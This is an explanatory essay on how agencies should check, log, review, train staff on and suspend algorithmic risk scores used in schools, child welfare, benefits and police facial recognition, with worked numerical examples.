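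She checks the main entries. The record lists 31 days of absence for Leo last year, which also gives him a high-risk rating for attendance. This surprises her, so she calls his old school. The school had kept him on its register for four weeks after he left and marked him absent every day, which accounts for 20 of the 31 days. He actually missed 11 days, which counts as low risk under Wisconsin's rules.

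The counsellor cannot correct the score herself, because she doesn't know how much the absences affected it. She asks the district to fix the record and recalculate the score, and notes on the file that the red label rests partly on a false entry. If nobody could recalculate it, she would have to treat the label only as a reason to look more closely at Leo's situation. The district sends a new score of 83. Leo's range is now 80 to 86, so his label is green, and about 3 in 100 pupils with a green label do not graduate on time.

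Neither score includes anything from this school year, so before deciding whether to close the file, she checks the current register. Leo has missed 8 of the first 30 days. At that rate he would miss 48 days in a school year of 180. His risk is probably higher than 3 in 100, though she has no table that shows by how much. She calls his mother and then talks to Leo. She asks about the eight days and does not mention the incorrect label.

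In one version of the story, Leo missed school for hospital treatment on a broken wrist, and the school office failed to record the reason. The treatment ended last week. The counsellor only needs to correct the register, ask his teachers whether he needs help catching up, and set a date four weeks later to check his attendance.

In the other version, his mother's shift at work has started earlier since September. Leo takes his six-year-old brother to a different school, and when he is going to be very late he stays at home. The counsellor offers to arrange a place for the brother at a breakfast club, and the mother accepts. In four weeks she will check the register, and if Leo is still missing days she will talk to him again. Her note might read:

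> Before seeing the score, I put the risk at 10 in 100. The original score of 72 (red) counted 20 days of absence that were recorded in error. The corrected score is 83 (green). The pupil has missed 8 of 30 days this term, which the score does not include. The pupil takes their brother to school. I offered a place at breakfast club, which was accepted. I will check the register on 15 November.

The scores and the register are the same in both versions, and only the conversation shows what help Leo needs. If she had trusted the first label, she might have sent his mother a warning about absences that never happened, and if she had trusted the second, she would have missed the problem with the mornings. Neither label would have justified moving him to a separate class. If Leo had told her he was afraid to go home, she would have started the school's child protection procedure that day, whatever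 the colour of his score.

### What published guidance leaves out

Two documents from earlier cases, one for school staff and one for social workers, cover parts of this procedure. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's page on its dropout tool covers step 1 well, and its advice to add newer local information covers part of step 5.

The page does not show counsellors how many red labels are wrong. It has a warning about missing data, but none about false data or about counting the same absences twice. It also does not list the actions a label can justify, a gap that mattered for the violence programme in Racine.

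Snow's article on the Supporting Families blog is better on human error. It suggests asking a colleague to argue the opposite view, and it recommends explicitly training staff on a tool's limits and on relying on their own expertise as well as the score. The invented social worker's call to the erratic mother illustrates steps 5 and 6 well.

The article gives a social worker no method for checking how often a score is wrong, though, and does not advise her to judge the case before she sees the score. In every example that states a score, the score is low and the worry is that a child may be in danger. The article could therefore prepare her well to question a green label, but it gives her no practice with a red one on a family that has done nothing wrong.

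## What the oversight of frontline use requires

A counsellor who follows the nine steps still depends on her agency, because she cannot work out alone how many red labels are wrong or give herself an extra half hour for each pupil. Yet agencies often defend a score by pointing to the official's judgement, as Bristol and New York did, and say much less about how they support that judgement.

### Green's case against relying on the official

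*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some tell officials to use their discretion, and others call for "meaningful" human involvement. All assume that officials can tell when the algorithm is wrong and will act on that judgement.

Green argues that the evidence is against this assumption. People follow bad advice and reject good advice, and their prejudices affect which advice they follow. Requiring human oversight therefore catches fewer errors than promised, but it still makes the tool look safe. An agency can then adopt a faulty or controversial tool that it would otherwise struggle to defend.

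The rule also changes who takes the blame. Suppose a benefits clerk who must review 60 flagged claims in a day stops a payment because of a false alarm. The company that sold the tool can say that the tool only gives advice, and the agency can say that the clerk decided. But the clerk did not choose the tool, the threshold or the number of claims, so a family harmed by the decision may find that everyone involved can blame someone else.

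Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency must justify using one for the decision at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight will work. The agency would test the tool before launch with the practitioners who will use it, and track their overrides afterwards. The public would review the justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only with democratic approval.

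Amsterdam did much of this with its welfare model, but it was free to ignore its Participation Council's call to end the project. Under Green's scheme, the city would have needed public approval before adopting the model.

### Where discretion does correct errors

Three findings count against the strongest version of Green's claim, that people cannot oversee algorithms. Allegheny's hotline workers often investigated families whose scores were wrongly low. The Colorado trial's teams chose better among high-scoring children when they saw the scores. Georgia State's advisers seem to have known things about their students that were not in the students' records.

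The three cases do not count against his proposal, because the officials could speak to the person or had a fresh account of what was wrong, and they had time to think. Overrides made predictions worse for people on probation, where the official often had little information that the tool lacked. Clerks in Polish job centres were allowed to change a profile but did not have time to do so. Whether discretion helps seems to depend on these working conditions, so an agency has to show that its own staff have the information and time they need.

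A more awkward objection is that Green's test applies only to new tools and leaves unexamined whether caseworkers can do the job without a score. In Amsterdam, more than half of the investigations that caseworkers started found nothing wrong. An agency that rejects an imperfect tool may therefore be keeping a worse process. Including ordinary practice in the test would address this and add little work, because a fair trial of a tool already needs a comparison group without it.

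Small agencies may also find the proposal too expensive. A rural school district cannot run a trial with 50 counsellors, but the state department or company that usually supplies its tool can run one trial for many districts and publish the results. Public approval is harder to obtain for many districts at once. Voters may also approve a tool whose mistakes fall on a small and unpopular group, so approval can only supplement the tests.

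### Who does what

Some of this work belongs to senior managers and some to analysts, and the agency should name a person for each task.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Set the purpose, the permitted uses and the forbidden ones | Head of the service, after public consultation |
| Check the tool on local cases | Analysts who did not build it |
| Test it with staff | Service managers with an outside researcher |
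| Write and update the one-page sheet | A named "owner" of the score |
| Give staff time and back their overrides | Team managers |
| Log the score, decision and reason | The official who decides |
| Review a sample blind | Experienced staff from another team |
| Answer reports of errors | The owner of the score |
| Hear appeals | Somebody with power to change the decision who took no part in it |
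| Suspend the tool and trace those affected | A senior manager who does not run the tool |

Some British police forces have not assigned these jobs clearly. The UK's data protection regulator audited five forces' use of facial recognition and made 107 recommendations, including clear senior oversight and staff who understand their roles, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Greater Manchester Police got a "limited" rating for searches of stored images because it had no policy for using the national database and no defined roles. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reported that the forces accepted 93 recommendations in full and the other 14 in part.

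English councils may have a similar problem with AI in children's services. The Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children’s social care* (July 2026) reports on a survey from late 2025 that 110 of 151 eligible authorities answered. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, 79% of respondents were using AI in children's services, but only 4% had an AI strategy specific to those services.

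The figures cover all AI, not only risk scores, so they would include a council whose social workers use an AI program to write up their visits. The gap is also smaller than it looks, because only 7% had no AI strategy of any kind. But a general strategy is unlikely to cover whether a social worker may use a score to decide which family to visit.

### Before anyone sees a score

The agency should first write down one decision the score is meant to improve. "Identify vulnerable children" is too vague to test, but with a goal like "Help counsellors choose which new ninth graders to talk to in September", someone can check a year later whether it happened. The same page should list what staff may not do with the score. Racine's middle schools might not have used a dropout label to choose pupils for a violence programme if the state had forbidden disciplinary uses.

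Analysts next test the model on several years of closed local cases that the developers did not use to build it, scoring each case using only what was on file at the time. They then count how many people with each label had the outcome, for the whole area and for each large group within it. Bristol's team instead tested its sexual exploitation model on the same children whose data was used to build it.

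Local numbers can be too small to give a precise rate. If 12 of the 40 pupils with red labels in a district did not graduate on time, the best estimate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 18% to 45%. A district of that size should combine several years of data or pool its data with neighbouring districts, and print the range on the sheet that staff get.

An accurate tool can still make decisions worse, so before launch the agency also has to test it with the people who will use it. Its own caseworkers should judge a set of closed cases, some with the score and some without, during a normal working day with the usual interruptions. The agency should deliberately put wrong scores on a few of these cases, which would be unethical on live ones, to learn how often staff catch a score that is far too low or far too high. It should tell staff afterwards which scores it altered.

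Officials reviewing an old file cannot talk to the caller or see that a parent is frightened, so this test misses some of what makes them good at their work. Before relying on the tool, the agency can run it for a few months and record the scores without showing them to frontline staff. Analysts can then compare the scores with the decisions staff made without them, and find faults in the data before those faults affect anyone.

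The results should be on a single page that opens beside the score. This example uses figures from Wisconsin's dropout tool, but the rules for using the tool are invented.

| Entry | What the sheet tells the counsellor |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Finishing high school on time. A high number is good. |
| Date | Calculated in September from last school year's records |
| Red label | About 30 in 100 do not finish on time, and 70 do |
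| Green label | About 3 in 100 do not finish on time. More than a third of all pupils who do not finish on time have this label. |
| Inputs | Include attendance, test results, suspensions, changes of school, race, family income and disability |
| Not included | Anything since September, and anything that nobody recorded |
| Permitted | Choosing whose file to read first; offering help that a family can refuse |
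| Forbidden | Discipline, moving a pupil to another class, passing the label to the police |
| Wrong entry or odd score | Name and telephone number of the owner, who replies within five school days |
| Last local check | Date, number of cases and who did it |

If the owner cannot fill in the two lines on labels, the agency is not ready to show the score to anybody.

### Time, authority and a way to report errors

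An agency can calculate how much time careful use will take. If a team gets 40 flagged cases a week and each takes half an hour, including reading the file and making a telephone call, the work takes 20 hours, or about half of one person's working week. A team with only ten hours to spare will skim. The manager can hire someone or raise the threshold until the team has time for every flagged case, but a higher threshold will miss more people who need attention. The manager should make and record this choice, because otherwise staff will make it themselves by closing files unread.

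Authority to override a score means little if officials get into trouble for using it. A manager should say in advance that she will judge decisions to override or follow the score by the evidence the official had that day, whatever happens later. Officials will quickly notice if she asks only those who depart from the score to explain their decisions.

Staff also need somewhere to report errors. Leo's counsellor got his false absences corrected, but other pupils who moved mid-year presumably have them too. Whoever receives her report should look for every affected pupil. Allegheny's fault lasted two and a half years, and each worker who noticed an odd score might have thought it was an isolated case.

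Input errors are likely where people still move data by hand. In the survey of English councils, 71% received safeguarding data from outside partners as email attachments and only 25% used automated transfers. Someone who retypes a file or works from an old copy can enter a wrong name or date.

The person scored can often spot an error that no employee would, so the agency should send them a notice. The notice should give the score and what it estimates, list the main entries behind it in plain language, and explain how to correct them. It should arrive before the agency does anything the person cannot refuse. But police should not post a risk grade to a flat that a woman shares with the man she reported, and an agency may need to see a child before it alerts a parent who may be hurting them. In such cases the official can delay the notice, write down why, and set a date for sending it.

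An appeal needs to go to someone who can reassess the evidence. A Polish mother in profile III would gain nothing from appealing if the reviewer only confirmed that the computer had added up her points correctly.

### What a log can show

Each log entry should record the score and its date, the model version, the official's first assessment, the final decision and one sentence explaining it. Entries for decisions that follow the score matter as much as entries for overrides.

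Suppose a child welfare agency uses a tool that recommends an investigation whenever the score is high. The log shows 200 high scores over three months. Staff overrode the recommendation in ten of these cases, or 5%, and investigated the other 190 families. The manager might conclude that the tool is nearly always right, or that her staff are hardly thinking. She cannot tell which from the log alone, just as one could not tell from the 95% acceptance rate in Spain.

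So she picks 50 of the 200 cases at random and gives them to experienced workers from another team. They see each file as it stood on the day of the decision, without the score or the decision. They would not have investigated 15 of the 50 cases (30%).

| | Reviewer would have investigated | Reviewer would not have investigated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official followed the score | 34 | 13 | 47 |
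| Official overrode the score | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 35 | 15 | 50 |

If the sample is typical, an independent reader would have disagreed with the score in about 60 of the 200 cases, while the officials overrode it in ten. With a sample of only 50, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%, but even 19% is almost four times the officials' 5% override rate. People doing the same job with the same files disagree with the tool far more often when they can't see its recommendation, most likely because the officials who can see it are deferring to it.

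The reviewers could also have disagreed with the officials because they are more lenient, or because they didn't know about something a caller said that nobody wrote down. The manager can test for leniency by asking a second reviewer to read the same 50 files blind. Suppose both reviewers would have closed 11 of them, and the officials investigated nine of those 11 families. Those nine are 19% of the 47 cases in which officials followed the score, and leniency in one reviewer cannot explain them.

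The officials' own first assessments are even better evidence. Suppose they had written "no investigation" in 56 of the 200 cases before seeing the score. They overrode the score in ten, so they changed their minds in at least 46 after seeing it. The manager should read the reasons for those 46 changes. A note such as "score prompted me to reread the 2024 hospital letter, which mentions a burn" shows that the score led the official to relevant evidence. If the only reason given in 30 of the notes is that the score was high, staff deferred to the score in those cases.

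The manager learns from the review that her agency is not getting the independent judgement it claims to have. The review does not prove that the 13 investigations were mistakes, because the reviewers might be wrong and the tool right. She still has to find out whether staff lack time, fear an argument or trust the tool more than their own judgement, because each problem needs a different remedy.

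A sample of only high scores also misses scores that were too low, which are the errors that matter most in a case like Lobna Hemid's. Reviewers should read some low-scoring files too, mixed in with the others so that they cannot guess which are which.

### People on whom nobody acted

The manager would like to settle the argument by checking what happened to the families, but she may never know what happened to the ten whose cases staff closed. If nobody visited, nobody looked for harm, so an empty file can mean either that the child was safe or that harm went unseen. The same is true of every family with a low score.

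A tool looks better than it is when outcomes are missing for the cases it did not flag. If a benefits office has 1,000 claims and the tool flags 200, investigators might check all 200 and find errors in 60. They check none of the other 800, so the tool seems to have caught every error. The office then checks 100 randomly chosen unflagged claims against payroll records and finds errors in four, which suggests about 32 errors among all 800. The tool would then have caught 60 of 92 errors, or about 65%. With only 100 checks this estimate is rough. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%, but it is unlikely to be close to 100%.

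A second problem arises if developers retrain the model on the office's records. They will treat the unflagged claims as correct because nobody found anything wrong with them, and the new model will learn not to flag the same kinds of claim.

Random checks are fair when they consist of paperwork, but sending an investigator to a family's home just to gather statistics is much harder to justify. In child protection, an agency can instead use records that do not depend on its own decisions, as the Colorado trial did with hospital visits. Hospital records miss harm that does not lead to a hospital visit, but they include children whom no investigator visited.

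### Evidence on training

Police use of facial recognition provides the clearest recent evidence of what staff understand about a computed result, though the technology differs from a risk score. An officer submits an image of a face, perhaps from a shop's security camera, and the software searches stored custody photographs for similar faces. The result measures how alike two pictures are, and the officer has to find out whether they show the same person.

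In 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, published *How police forces and the National Crime Agency use retrospective facial recognition*. According to passages quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, some investigators did not know that a match was "intelligence rather than evidence" and that they had to make further inquiries before acting on it. Experienced investigators generally knew this. Inspectors also found a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on a match and taken inappropriate action.

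The campaign group Big Brother Watch summarised this as officers treating the scores as "entirely accurate". The quoted passages are milder, and they do not show how common the mistake was. A Home Office survey gives some idea. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reported that roughly a third of officers were wrong or unsure about whether a match met the legal standard for evidence of identity, and nearly two thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. Only 13% of those eligible, 779 people, answered the survey. If they were the keenest users, the rest may know even less.

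More training may not solve the problem. HMICFRS's press release on the inspection, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, calls for it, but the survey cannot show that the untrained officers were the ones who got the answer wrong. Green concludes that training reduces automation bias in general but does not eliminate it.

There appears to be no good estimate of how much training improves frontline officials' use of risk scores, or how long any improvement lasts. Every team in the Colorado trial received training, and the Allegheny workers who missed training also had less job experience, so neither case isolates the effect of training.

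These cases still give some guidance on what training should cover. Staff in both Colorado counties generally understood that the score did not include the new allegation, and this seems to have been the most useful thing they knew. A short session on what one tool leaves out, using local cases in which it was wrong, is therefore probably more useful than a long course on how algorithms work. Staff who join later need it too. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the Metropolitan Police did not refresh its training on live facial recognition or officially record how many staff had completed it, so the force could not easily have known who had missed the training.

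An agency can measure the effect of its training at little cost. It trains a randomly chosen half of its staff in January and the other half in July. In February and June, everyone judges the same 20 practice files, ten with a sensible score and ten with a wrong one. Suppose that in February untrained staff follow eight of the ten wrong scores and trained staff follow five. By June, the trained staff follow seven. The training worked, but most of the benefit was gone in five months, so the agency should repeat it more often or change it.

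The ten sensible scores are included because training that teaches people only to be suspicious will make them reject sensible scores along with wrong ones. An agency that counted only how many wrong scores staff rejected would mistake this for success.

### Audits that nobody carries out

Rules on logging and review are easy to neglect. Police forces in England and Wales must audit 1% of their facial recognition records. National police figures cited in the inspectorate's report show that two forces audited the correct number and ten audited more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not access the national database, and 22 sent in incomplete information or none. These add up to the 43 territorial forces, so only 12 could show that they had complied.

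Auditing one per cent of records is also too little for a small force. Some forces made fewer than 1,000 searches in the year to March 2026, so if each search produces one record, they would audit fewer than ten records. If officers mishandled one search in ten, an auditor who read ten files at random would have about a 35% chance of seeing no mishandled search. A fixed minimum, such as 50 files a year, would serve small organisations better than a percentage.

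Forces also lacked the data to tell how much facial recognition contributed to their investigations, although together they make more than 300,000 searches a year. Without a record of what officers did after each search, a force can give examples of criminals it caught this way but cannot tell how often a match led officers to the wrong person. The regulator's auditors recommended comprehensive logging and regular accuracy checks.

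### Rules for stopping

People who have spent years on a tool usually want a little longer to fix it, as Amsterdam's project manager did. Stopping is easier if the agency agrees before launch, when nobody yet has anything to defend, on the conditions for suspending the tool.

The rules should be specific enough that a clerk could tell when one applies. For the child welfare agency with 200 high scores, they might require the agency to suspend the model if it stops using one of its data sources for any reason, if the false alarm share in the yearly check is more than ten percentage points above the figure on the sheet, or if more than one in ten log entries lacks a reason. The rule on data sources would have applied in Bristol when the police chose to run the exploitation model without the council's data. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and an agency with few cases will need wider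 margins to avoid suspending its model because of chance variation.

The rule for blind reviews should be less strict. Disagreement of 30% is a reason to talk to staff and repeat the review, and a reason to suspend the tool only if nothing has changed after six months.

When an agency suspends a tool, its officials go back to choosing cases some other way, and some people will wait longer if the score was helping. The agency therefore needs a fallback ready, or managers will be reluctant to suspend the tool. The fallback can be as simple as a list of pupils who have missed more than 20 days of school.

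It also helps if someone outside the organisation using the tool can stop its use. According to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, the British government plans an independent body that can pause police use of facial recognition, and wants forces to show independent evidence that the technology does not discriminate. The plan concerns facial recognition and would not apply to a council's risk scores.

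### Finding the people already flagged

Switching off a model does not remove the scores it has already produced. A high score may stay in a case file for years, and other people may have copied it into a referral, meeting minutes or a police record. The inspectorate found a similar problem with custody photographs, some of which remained available for facial recognition searches after the police should have deleted them.

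An agency that has kept its log can trace the effects of a fault. It recalculates every score from the period of the fault, as Allegheny did, and looks for people whose category changes. Suppose 1,900 families were scored while the fault lasted and 140 were put in the wrong category, 50 because their scores were too low and 90 because their scores were too high. Staff should look at the 50 first, because a child may still be in danger. For each of the 90, somebody has to read what the official did, decide whether the other evidence justified it, and correct the file and any copies sent elsewhere.

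Families who faced an investigation or lost money because of the error should get a letter that admits the error and explains how to claim a remedy. For a family whose file was merely read too soon, correcting the record is probably enough, because a letter telling the parents that an algorithm had wrongly flagged them might do more harm than the error did.

All this depends on which records the agency decides to keep from the start. It can recalculate a score only if it has kept the model, its documentation and the data as they were when it produced the score, and it can find copies only if it recorded where it sent them. These records carry privacy risks, so the agency should store them apart from the working files, let very few people see them, and delete them once the time for challenging the decisions has passed. Bristol shut down its exploitation models without keeping such records,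 so it has no reliable way to tell the children it wrongly flagged from those it missed.
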